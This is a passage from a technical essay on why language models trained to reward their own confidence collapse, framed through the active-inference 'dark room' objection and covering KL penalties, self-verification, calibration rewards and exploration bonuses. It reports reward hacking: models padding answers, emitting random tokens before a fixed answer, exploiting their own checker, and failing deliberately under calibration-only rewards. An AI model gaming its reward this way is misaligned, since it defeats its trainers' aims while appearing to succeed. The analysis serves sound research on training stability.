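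Household agents have not had a comparable test. In ALFWorld, as in the Maze world, nothing happens unless the agent acts. A better test would use a house in which other people move things around. An agent that repeated one command would then sometimes predict wrongly, unless it found a room that nobody else visited.

### Changing the observations or changing the model

An animal that walks into a dark room changes what it observes, whereas a language model trained on its own confidence changes the probabilities that both measure its confidence and generate its text.

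Friston's main reply is that a dark room can still be surprising because the observations differ from the model's predictions. That reply has no basis when a model samples text from its own distribution and scores it with the same distribution, because the KL divergence between the two is always zero. This holds whatever the model comes to write, so no kind of output can be more surprising on average than the model predicts.

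*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes both language-model training and active inference. In its account of active inference, an agent choosing an action measures the surprise of the predicted observations against its goal. A confidence reward instead measures surprise against the model's own prediction. Even the bare agent in Thornton's dilemma, which had no interpretation of its own, took its probabilities from outside data.

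One experiment on confidence rewards was closer to the original objection. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to compute the reward, so training could no longer change the measure. The model instead learned to pad its answers with an already solved problem, which was easy to predict under the copy's fixed expectations, as a dark room is for the animal.

A language model also writes the context for its next prediction. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active-inference agents whose output becomes part of their own "sensory" state. It compares this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

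Later evidence suggests that large models do respond differently to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the next-token entropy of chat models was three to four times lower on text they had written themselves than on other text. When five models from different developers read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each was most certain when reading its own. A base model showed almost no such difference, which is consistent with its having no influence over what it reads during initial training.

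They also found a feedback effect that needs no further training. When a large base model generated text at low temperature, its entropy fell as the text went on, apparently because unsurprising tokens accumulated in the context. This differs from the dark room, which doesn't get darker because an animal sits in it. The feedback probably makes collapse easier in some cases. But collapse can't require a model to recognize its own text, because G. and Lindsey found almost no sign of such recognition in models of around 2 billion parameters, and several of the models that collapsed were about that size.

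The other important difference is that language models have no bodies to maintain. Hohwy argued that hunger would eventually drive an animal out of the dark room. A model that always answers 1 never runs out of anything it needs, and its uselessness is a problem for the people who trained it.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, Pezzulo and colleagues argue that generative AI differs fundamentally from active-inference agents. They say living things learn their models by acting in the world, which gives them a sense that some outcomes matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear once models get faster feedback on the effects of their actions. The household agents' behavior supports Pezzulo and colleagues on this point, because the agents received feedback after every command but feedback alone gave them no reason to leave.

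Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that closing the loop between action and perception would make language models more active, as they learned to change the world to match their predictions. In their view, a model has a minimal version of this loop when it trains in an environment where its actions influence its reward. The household agents trained in such an environment, but they made their predictions come true by doing almost nothing. This is only a partial test of the prediction, which was mainly about models whose effects on the world feed into the training of later models.

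A related forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, has a table translating between the two fields, which matches the next token of the training data to sensory input. That works for initial training, when the text comes from people. Under a confidence reward, the tokens are the model's own actions, and the problem may be the only sensory input.

The household agent is therefore the better match for the animal in the objection. The simulated house determined what the agent saw, so confidence alone could not make its predictions correct. It could learn how the house worked or choose commands with obvious results, which is nearly the choice the objection describes. After the collapse, the entropy of the states it visited was 0.09, compared with 0.91 for a healthy agent of the same size.

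Wang calls the collapse a dark room that the training algorithm built by itself, and the mirror image of the noisy-television trap. Wang also cites a precedent from active inference, where Champion and colleagues studied an agent in 2024 that mastered a single action and kept repeating it.

### Sharpening and reward hacking as rival explanations

He and colleagues explain the confidence results by *sharpening*, in which training shifts probability toward outputs that a model already favors. Sharpening accounts for the early gains, because a model's favorite answer is often better than its average one. It also helps explain the timing of collapse, since models whose confidence was a good guide to correctness lasted longer. The dark-room objection predicts neither the gains nor the timing. It gives no reason why an agent that minimizes surprise would become better at mathematics before collapsing,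 and no estimate of how long the collapse should take.

The objection's predictions are even worse for small training sets. A model trained on a closed set of 32 problems became certain of its answers but still performed well outside that set. Although such a small set seems like an ideal dark room, the model had not entered one in the sense of a place where it achieves nothing else.

Sharpening also leaves some of these failures unexplained. In the theorem for majority votes, the model ends up with one final answer per problem but keeps the relative probabilities of all the different solutions that lead to it. This doesn't explain why a model would produce random tokens or give the same answer to every problem. The latter probably requires an effect shared between problems. Sharpening is also a poor explanation for the household agents, because a favorite prediction earned nothing extra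 if it was wrong.

The term *reward hacking* fits a wider range of cases. He and colleagues use it when majority-vote reward rises while accuracy falls. It also covers the random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues found, which fit the dark-room objection poorly because most of that text was extremely unpredictable.

But calling something reward hacking doesn't predict which trick the model will find. A model rewarded for long answers may pad them, and one rewarded for pleasing a reader may flatter. The dark-room objection is more specific. It predicts that an agent rewarded for predictability will reduce the variety of whatever the reward measures. The final answers did become less varied under majority vote, as did the movements of the household agents. The objection doesn't predict the exact form of the text, which depends on details such as whether the reward formula divides by length.

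*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the idea much more broadly, calling any state that brings an AI agent a high reward its "dark room". Its example is a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can keep washing them. The robot is reward hacking, but it is busy and its surroundings need not be predictable. If every rewarding state counts as a dark room, the term adds nothing to "reward hacking". The narrower meaning is more useful because evidence can show that a failure doesn't fit it.

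Low entropy is not enough to identify a dark room either, because a model can also become very predictable by learning to solve the problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy usually collapses during training with verifiable rewards too, which limits further improvement. G. and Lindsey cite a finding that the limits on update size in algorithms such as GRPO push entropy down even when the rewards are random. He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster with majority votes than with known answers, but it fell with both.

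An 8B household agent trained with an auxiliary loss also showed the symptoms the objection predicts, even though it was not rewarded for predictability. It failed in 27 evaluations in a row while its output entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Anyone who looked only at its behavior could have taken it for a surprise minimizer.

The dark-room objection is most useful as a warning about what to measure, since perfect predictions can hide a complete failure at the task. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. The collapsed household agent predicted accurately but no longer benefited from its predictions.

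## Can a reference model or an outside reward prevent collapse?

The animal in Friston's argument inherits a model that makes darkness surprising, but a language model trained on its own confidence has no fixed equivalent. The trainer can provide one by penalizing departures from a frozen copy of the original model or by adding a reward from outside the model.

### The reference model as a prior

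Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring text. They call this "distribution collapse" and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is instead

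π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for text y and Z rescales as before. This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to B, the correct answer. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of B by about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76. With β = 2 the evidence counts for less, and B reaches only 0.41.

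Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves again in a few lines. In active inference terms, π* is a distribution over preferred outcomes, and the trainer is using the same divergence objective that made the agent choose the varied room over the monotonous one. Korbak and colleagues also draw this connection, and argue that such methods avoid distribution collapse because they treat the agent as a generative model rather than a rule for picking the best action.

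In this formula, the reference model defines which outputs are usual and the reward which are wanted. The reference model stays fixed, like an animal's prior preferences, but the probabilities it assigns come from its earlier training and reflect its common mistakes. If it gives a wrong answer half the time, the penalty also discourages the trained model from moving away from that answer.

The penalty is also usually weak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two outputs that are equally probable under the reference model but whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the best policy makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, which in practice will never be sampled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every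 output with some probability, but that does not justify its conclusion that the model cannot collapse to a narrow distribution.

### A confidence reward with a fixed reference

Now replace the checker's reward with the sequence log probability, r(y) = log π(y), without dividing by length. Using natural logarithms, the trainer maximizes

E[ log π(y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

= E[ log π(y) ] − β E[ log π(y) ] + β E[ log π_ref(y) ]

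= −(1 − β) H(π) + β E[ log π_ref(y) ]

The last step holds because the average log probability is the negative of the entropy. GRPO treats the reward as a constant even though it depends on π, but this makes no difference here because the omitted term averages to zero.

If β is below 1, the objective penalizes entropy. Suppose the model is certain of one answer and moves a small probability ε to another. Its entropy rises by roughly ε log(1/ε), while the other term changes only in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε, the entropy penalty is always larger than any gain from the other term, so every deterministic policy whose answer has nonzero probability under the reference model is a local maximum. The best of these policies gives the reference model's most probable answer.

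In the example with three answers and β = 0.5, the untrained model scores −1.03. A model certain of A scores −0.35, one certain of B scores −0.60, and one certain of C, the least likely answer, scores −0.80. All three score higher than the untrained model. With β = 0.005, the three certain models score between −0.003 and −0.008, so the penalty hardly distinguishes between the answers.

At β = 1 the entropy term disappears and only E[log π_ref(y)] remains. Maximizing this minimizes average surprise under a fixed model, so the best policy always produces that model's single most probable output, like the agent in the room with the repeating sound.

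Above 1 the sign of the entropy term changes, and the objective has a single maximum:

π(y) = π_ref(y)^( β/(β−1) ) / Z

| β | Power | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A strong enough penalty therefore stops the feedback loop, which without a fixed reference continues until the model is certain. But the power is always above 1, so the trained model is always sharper than the reference model. If B is the right answer, training lowers accuracy at every β, and a strong penalty can only keep the drop small.

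The threshold also appears if training proceeds in rounds, with the reward held fixed during each round. For one such round, He and colleagues derive the best policy, which without length normalization is π_ref(y) × π(y)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Starting from the reference model with β = 2, repeated rounds raise the original probabilities to the powers 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. With β = 0.5, the powers are 3, 7 and 15 and grow without limit.

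### Length and rescaling

Most published runs divide the log probability by the number of tokens, T, which makes the reward much smaller relative to the penalty. If every answer has the same length, βT replaces β in the derivation. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.005, which looks far below the threshold of 1, but for answers of 1,000 tokens βT is 5. The model should then settle at a power of 1.25, which is only mild sharpening. At this β, βT reaches the threshold when answers are 200 tokens long, so a model that shortens its answers makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward.

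The experiments went worse than this calculation suggests. With this reward and this β, Qwen2.5-3B had broken down by step 20. The difference may arise because GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. This multiplies the reward by 1/σ but doesn't change the penalty, so the relevant quantity becomes βσT. With 1,000-token answers and a σ of 0.05, βσT is 0.25, well below 1. As the model becomes more certain, its answers tend to earn more similar rewards, so σ falls and the penalty becomes even weaker relative to the reward.

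This calculation is idealized, because real answers differ in length and σ varies from one problem to the next. But it does show that a trainer can tell little from β alone about whether the penalty is strong enough.

### How much did the penalty help?

He and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty for each of their five rewards. With majority vote, a penalty of β = 0.005 brought small early gains but delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady. With the rewards based on token entropy and log probability, the penalty slightly improved the accuracy of the most confident answers but did not prevent collapse. Self-certainty was the only exception they noted. Even with that reward, the penalty does not always prevent a loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B model on self-certainty with the same β, and it ended below its starting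 accuracy.

According to He and colleagues, a penalty designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilize training in which the rewards change with the policy. This claim seems too general, because the derivation gives a stable result whenever the penalty is strong enough. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a penalty of about the usual strength is not enough.

A rough calculation shows why for majority voting. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a problem 60 percent of the time. If it starts giving that answer every time, its average reward rises from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. If the reference model gives the same answer with probability q, the trained model's KL divergence from it must then be at least log(1/q).

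| Change in behavior | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.005 | Penalty at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives its favorite answer | 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Always gives an answer it used to give once in 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.035 | 0.69 |
| Writes 300 nearly random tokens, each adding 2 to the divergence | 600 | 3 | 60 |

At the usual β, the gain of 0.4 is much larger than the penalty for either change in the final answer. The penalty does deter long stretches of nonsense, so it protects the text much better than the answer. A model could still write ordinary mathematics and give the same answer to every problem, much like the Qwen model that reasoned correctly and then answered 0.

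At β = 0.1, the model could still settle on its most likely answer but would lose reward by giving the same unlikely answer to every question. A stronger penalty might therefore allow the early gains and prevent the worst collapse. He and colleagues report no results in this range, and the calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling, which would change the numbers.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) keeps the majority-vote reward but removes both the reward and the KL penalty from the tokens of the final answer, so that training can't directly reinforce a fixed answer. The model could still reach agreement by corrupting its reasoning, but the paper proves that the KL divergence would then grow at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning, and concludes from this that the method prevents collapse.

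The proof assumes that a collapse disturbs a constant share of the reasoning. A model that wrote sensible mathematics and added one short sentence steering toward the answer 1 would receive a very small penalty. The proof also shows only that the penalty grows, not that it exceeds the reward at a particular β.

A trainer can also stop training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. In the work it describes, the penalties let a model score higher on the reward it was trained on, but not on what the trainers really wanted. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' advice to stop early when training on confidence rewards.

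### Rewards that the model cannot set

Unlike a KL penalty, a reward for correct answers can favor B even when the reference model prefers A. He et al. describe two ways to get such a reward without human labels.

One option is to use existing text. Several recent methods ask a model to reason about a passage and then reward it for correctly predicting what comes next. This rewards low surprise, but as in initial training, the model has no influence over the text it predicts.

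The other is to use tasks whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A computer can test a proposed integral at a few points, run a program against its tests, or check a formal proof. These checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, whereas a majority vote becomes less informative as the model's answers converge.

He and colleagues tested a version in which the model does the checking itself. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One way to reach 93 from 25, 4 and 7 is 25 × 4 − 7. The player has to search for this solution but can check it with two steps of arithmetic.

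The base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were trained on 4,000 puzzles. After proposing an expression, the model was asked in a second prompt whether the expression used each number exactly once and equaled the target. Its answer, true or false, determined the reward. Both models scored higher on new puzzles than models rewarded for sequence log probability.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checker. The checker's accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. The rising share is better evidence than the checker's accuracy, because a checker that called everything correct would also be right more than half the time once the model solved more than half of the puzzles.

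The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60 percent and improved to more than 80. It succeeded with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried. The base model succeeded only with the stricter prompt, which told it to reject missing or invalid expressions and not to look for its own solution. Self-verification therefore requires a model that follows instructions well enough to apply the checking rule.

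He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but it is only partly external. The rules of arithmetic come from outside the model, but the model being trained is the judge that applies them. A judge that always answers "true" would give the model the maximum reward for any output, so the dark-room problem remains. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains models to judge their own responses against checklists, found that overly generous verdicts can inflate the reward. It averages several verdicts on each item, keeps training the judge on examples with known labels, and penalizes "yes" verdicts on items that fail. The known labels give the judge a standard that doesn't change as the model trains.

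Countdown is also an easy case, because a short program could check every answer perfectly. He and colleagues present the result as preliminary evidence, and it doesn't yet show that a model can judge its own work on problems without such a program.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Confidence is useful to people if it tells them when a model is likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is

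reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p². This grows with p, so the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

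The details of the reward formula matter a great deal. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 40 percent chance of being right. The model can give that answer and state 40 percent confidence, give it and state a higher confidence, or give an obviously wrong answer and state zero confidence. The table shows the expected reward for each choice under three formulas.

| Behavior | Correctness and Brier score | Brier score alone | Correctness and log score |
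|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Best answer, confidence 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −1.02 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model earns the most by failing deliberately. This is a dark room in the strict sense, since the model predicts its own results perfectly and achieves nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, invite this behavior, particularly in larger models.

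Adding a reward for correctness removes the dark room with the Brier score but not with the *log score*, which is the log of the probability that the stated confidence gave to the actual result, or the negative of surprise. An honest answer with a 40 percent chance of being right leaves so much surprise that the reward for correctness can't compensate. With the weights in the table, the model scores higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues prove their result for any proper scoring rule whose values stay within suitable bounds, which includes the Brier score but not the log score, because surprise has no upper limit.

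Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, but first removed some of those paragraphs so that the model often had to guess. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
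| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model became much better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. On mathematics, its calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed near 73 percent, but a separate classifier, trained to predict whether the other model's answers were right, did equally well. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

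Damani and colleagues also tested how well the probability of the answer's own tokens predicts correctness after ordinary training. On the questions about paragraphs, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 72 percent of the time. On mathematics the figure was 52 percent, hardly better than chance. They explain that the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so it then gives that answer a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. The measure covers only the tokens of the final answer, but the result suggests caution about using output probabilities to judge answers in mathematics.

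### Mixing confidence with correctness

A trainer could also add an ordinary confidence reward to a verifiable one, but this risks collapse. In the household agents that collapsed, GRPO amplified a tiny extra reward in groups where every attempt failed.

The effect on such groups depends on the kind of confidence term. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the others. If the trainer adds a reward proportional to confidence, the most confident answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. With the Brier score the signs are reversed, so training discourages the most overconfident answer, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies this useful signal.

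Rewarding a model for lower confidence in its wrong solutions may still reinforce those solutions. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the solution and the confidence report as separate blocks of text, which should keep a solution from gaining credit merely because the model doubted it. All these methods make confidence more trustworthy, but they still depend on outside information because they need known answers during training.

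### Why low entropy is not collapse

Verifiable rewards also make models more certain. Jin and colleagues tried 19 variants of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, which have known answers. These are the averages over five mathematics tests for some of the variants.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
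| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, entropy held near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantages | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

With four updates per batch, entropy fell by about 95 percent while accuracy more than doubled. Across all 19 variants, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, but accuracy stayed between 42.2 and 45.7 percent. Entropy alone is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model has collapsed.

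In the example with three answers, both a verifiable reward and a confidence reward can drive entropy to zero when β is very small. The verifiable reward makes the model certain of B, the correct answer, but the confidence reward most likely makes it certain of A. When all the sampled answers are wrong, a verifiable reward gives each an advantage of zero, while majority voting would reinforce the most common mistake.

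Some variety is still lost, and GX-Chen and colleagues use "mode collapse" to mean this loss, not a fall in performance. If two correct solutions earn the same reward and one is 15 times as probable under the reference model, it is still 15 times as probable under the best policy, whatever the value of β. A verifiable reward thus removes wrong answers but doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to other correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues correct for this by giving a higher reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces.

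Real training can narrow the model further than this. Jin and colleagues trace the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens appear in more samples, so training raises their probability more often, and unsampled tokens lose probability. With four updates per batch, the share of MATH500 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 95.6 to 90.8 percent, even though its accuracy on single attempts rose from 43.8 to 72.1 percent.

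Calibration also gets worse. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model usually gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO with known answers raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse. A confidence reward applied after such training would probably be less informative, because the model is then nearly as sure of its mistakes as of its correct answers.

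## Can exploration bonuses and information rewards prevent collapse?

A trainer without an external reward can try to prevent collapse by rewarding the model for producing varied outputs or for gaining information. Researchers building classifiers faced a similar problem decades ago, and their remedy helps show what such rewards can achieve.

### Firm but fair

A classifier gives each input a probability for every category. To improve it on unlabeled data, a designer can train it to be confident by minimizing the average entropy of its predictions. But Gomes, Krause and Perona explain in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* that the classifier can lower this entropy just by removing the boundaries between categories, so that every input goes into the same one.

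In the early 1990s Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, proposed a criterion they called "firm but fair". The classifier should be decisive about each input but use all the categories about equally often. Their objective is the *mutual information* between input and label, which measures how much the label reveals about the input:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

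This has the same form as the information gain of an exploring agent. Suppose a classifier sees a photo of a cat and then a photo of a dog.

| Label for the cat | Label for the dog | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| "Cat" | "Cat" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Cat" | "Dog" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
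| "Dog" | "Cat" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Each of the last three rows minimizes entropy. Maximizing mutual information rules out giving both photos the same label, but the correct and swapped labels score equally well. Bridle and colleagues warn that any completely confident split into groups of similar size is a global maximum of mutual information, however unnatural the groups are.

Gomes and colleagues penalize complicated boundaries, because a classifier with enough categories could otherwise put each input in its own category. They also show how to replace the preference for equally sized categories with any expected distribution, which is useful when some categories are known to be rarer.

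Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, applied the idea to classifiers that have to work on a new kind of image. They train a network on labeled images, then freeze its last layer and adapt the rest to unlabeled images by maximizing mutual information. The frozen layer ties the labels to their original meanings, but the network can still make mistakes. If it gives an image a probability of 0.4 for the wrong category and 0.3 for the right one, training may push the 0.4 to 1. To reduce such errors, they group similar images and use the groups to assign provisional labels. The whole method raised the best average accuracy on one standard set of images from 67.6 to 71.8 percent.

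Rewarding mutual information between problem and answer would also penalize a language model that collapses to answering 1 to every problem, because its mutual information is zero. But on 100 problems, a model that was certain of each answer would earn the maximum reward for any 100 different answers, even if all were wrong. The correct answers might score lower, because some problems could share an answer.

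The main methods for language models encourage variety among several answers to the same problem, whereas the classifier remedy encourages variety across inputs. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from training with known answers, where the risk of collapse is lower.

| What the method keeps varied | Method | Reward used in the experiments below |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens | Entropy bonus, asymmetric clipping | Known answers, or majority vote together with a novelty reward |
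| Reasoning | Novelty reward | Majority vote, known answers |
| Final answers | Bonus for rare answers, penalty for repeats | Known answers only |

### Entropy bonuses and clipping

The simplest exploration bonus adds α H(π), the policy's entropy times a weight α, to the quantity that training maximizes. With a confidence reward, this partly cancels the reward itself. When the reward is the sequence log probability and the KL penalty has weight β, the objective becomes

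−(1 − α − β) H(π) + β E[ log π_ref(y) ]

and if α + β is above 1, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y)^( β/(α+β−1) ) / Z

In the example with three answers and β = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| α | Power | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

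At α = 1 the bonus cancels the confidence reward, so training leaves the model unchanged. A larger bonus makes it less certain than the reference model. No value of α makes B more probable than A, so the bonus can keep the model from becoming certain but can't correct a mistaken preference. The bonus is easier to combine with majority voting than with a confidence reward, because a model can reach the same final answer through varied reasoning.

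*Asymmetric clipping* changes how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. GRPO divides the token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling. If the token has a positive advantage, raising its probability no longer improves the objective once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε_high. If the advantage is negative, lowering its probability no longer improves the objective once the ratio falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε values are usually 0.2. A token that starts at 0.01 therefore has no incentive to rise past 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. Raising ε_high mainly lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch.

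Jin and colleagues tested both methods with known answers. Raising ε_high to 0.28 stopped entropy from falling and even increased it. Raising ε_low to 0.28 instead let training suppress rare tokens further, and entropy fell more steeply than under any other clipping rule they tried.

They found that a fixed weight for the entropy bonus is hard to choose, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise quickly. They also tried an adaptive version, which applies the bonus only when entropy is below a target and increases the weight until entropy recovers. With the target set at the model's original entropy, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose higher than without the bonus, though the average over five tests barely changed. Small fixed bonuses also made the model less overconfident, and a small negative bonus made it more overconfident.

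Their results on training data are another reason not to equate low entropy with collapse. Models trained on fewer problems had lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. In majority-vote training, small sets were also safer.

### Adding novelty to the majority vote

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested exploration rewards in training without known answers. Its method, EVOL-RL, combines majority voting with a reward for unusual reasoning, an entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping.

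The novelty of a response depends on how closely its reasoning resembles that of the other responses to the same problem. A separate program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The trainer averages two similarities, the response's mean similarity to others on its side of the vote and its similarity to the closest response on either side. Low similarity means high novelty. The rewards are:

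- 0.5 to 1 for a response that agrees with the majority, depending on its novelty
- −1 to −0.5 for a response that disagrees, also depending on its novelty
- −1 for a response without a valid final answer

Any majority response therefore earns more than any minority response. Novelty matters most when all the responses agree, because the model would then learn nothing from majority voting alone. If four agreeing responses earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 under EVOL-RL, their advantages are −1.21, −0.73, 0.73 and 1.21. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a reward for variety here, just as it amplified a reward for predictability in Wang's household agents.

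Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of problems without using the answers. The table shows the model's scores on the 2025 AIME, which was not among the training problems. Before training, the model solved 5.5 percent of the AIME problems on a single attempt and 30.0 percent at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training problems | Majority vote, single attempt | EVOL-RL, single attempt | Majority vote, once in 16 | EVOL-RL, once in 16 |
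|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 6.8% | 17.5% | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| MATH500 | 7.2% | 16.1% | 29.9% | 41.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 17.1% | 18.5% | 42.0% |

Majority-vote training made the model more accurate on most tests but reduced the range of problems it could solve with repeated attempts. After training this way on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it solved 16.7 percent of them whether it had one attempt or 16, apparently because it had settled on one answer to nearly every problem. When trained with EVOL-RL instead, it solved 20.6 percent on one attempt and 40.9 percent at least once in 16.

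Entropy and answer length fell sharply at first under both methods. Under EVOL-RL, entropy, length and accuracy later recovered together, while under majority voting they stayed low or flat. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one other response was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent under majority voting and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent under EVOL-RL. The extra variety included correct answers that could later become the majority answer.

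The contribution of each component depended on the training problems. These are the single-attempt scores of the same model on the 2025 AIME.

| Version | Trained on MATH500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full EVOL-RL | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Without novelty | 11.1% | 15.9% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Without the entropy bonus or asymmetric clipping | 12.5% | 9.2% |

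Novelty mattered more with the larger set. With the smaller set, removing only the entropy bonus left the model close to its original 5.5 percent, a worse result than removing both the bonus and the clipping change. The components interact, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

The same additions helped when Zhou and colleagues trained with known answers. Single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 7.1 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 9.0 points higher. Part of EVOL-RL's advantage therefore comes from exploration that helps even when a model isn't training on its own votes.

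Zhou and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently small reward for variety keeps all the probability on correct solutions and spreads it over every type of them. The proof assumes that the trainer knows which solutions are correct. If the trainer rewarded agreement with a fixed majority answer instead of correctness, then by the same argument the reward for variety would spread probability over every way of reaching that answer, even if that answer were wrong.

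These experiments are better evidence about lost variety than about complete collapse. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, plain majority voting left single-attempt accuracy below its starting value in only one of 30 cases. EVOL-RL might even give a high reward to the failure that Shafayat and colleagues found, random tokens followed by the answer 1, because the answers would all agree and the random text would differ between responses.

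### Rewarding rare answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, apply exploration to final answers instead of reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on problems with known answers and counted the different answers each model had given to each problem. Ordinary training reduced this variety even on problems the model had never solved. GRPO can't learn anything from such problems, so the loss of variety must have spread from solved ones. This is independent evidence that the effects of training spread between problems, as in Ding's explanation of collapse.

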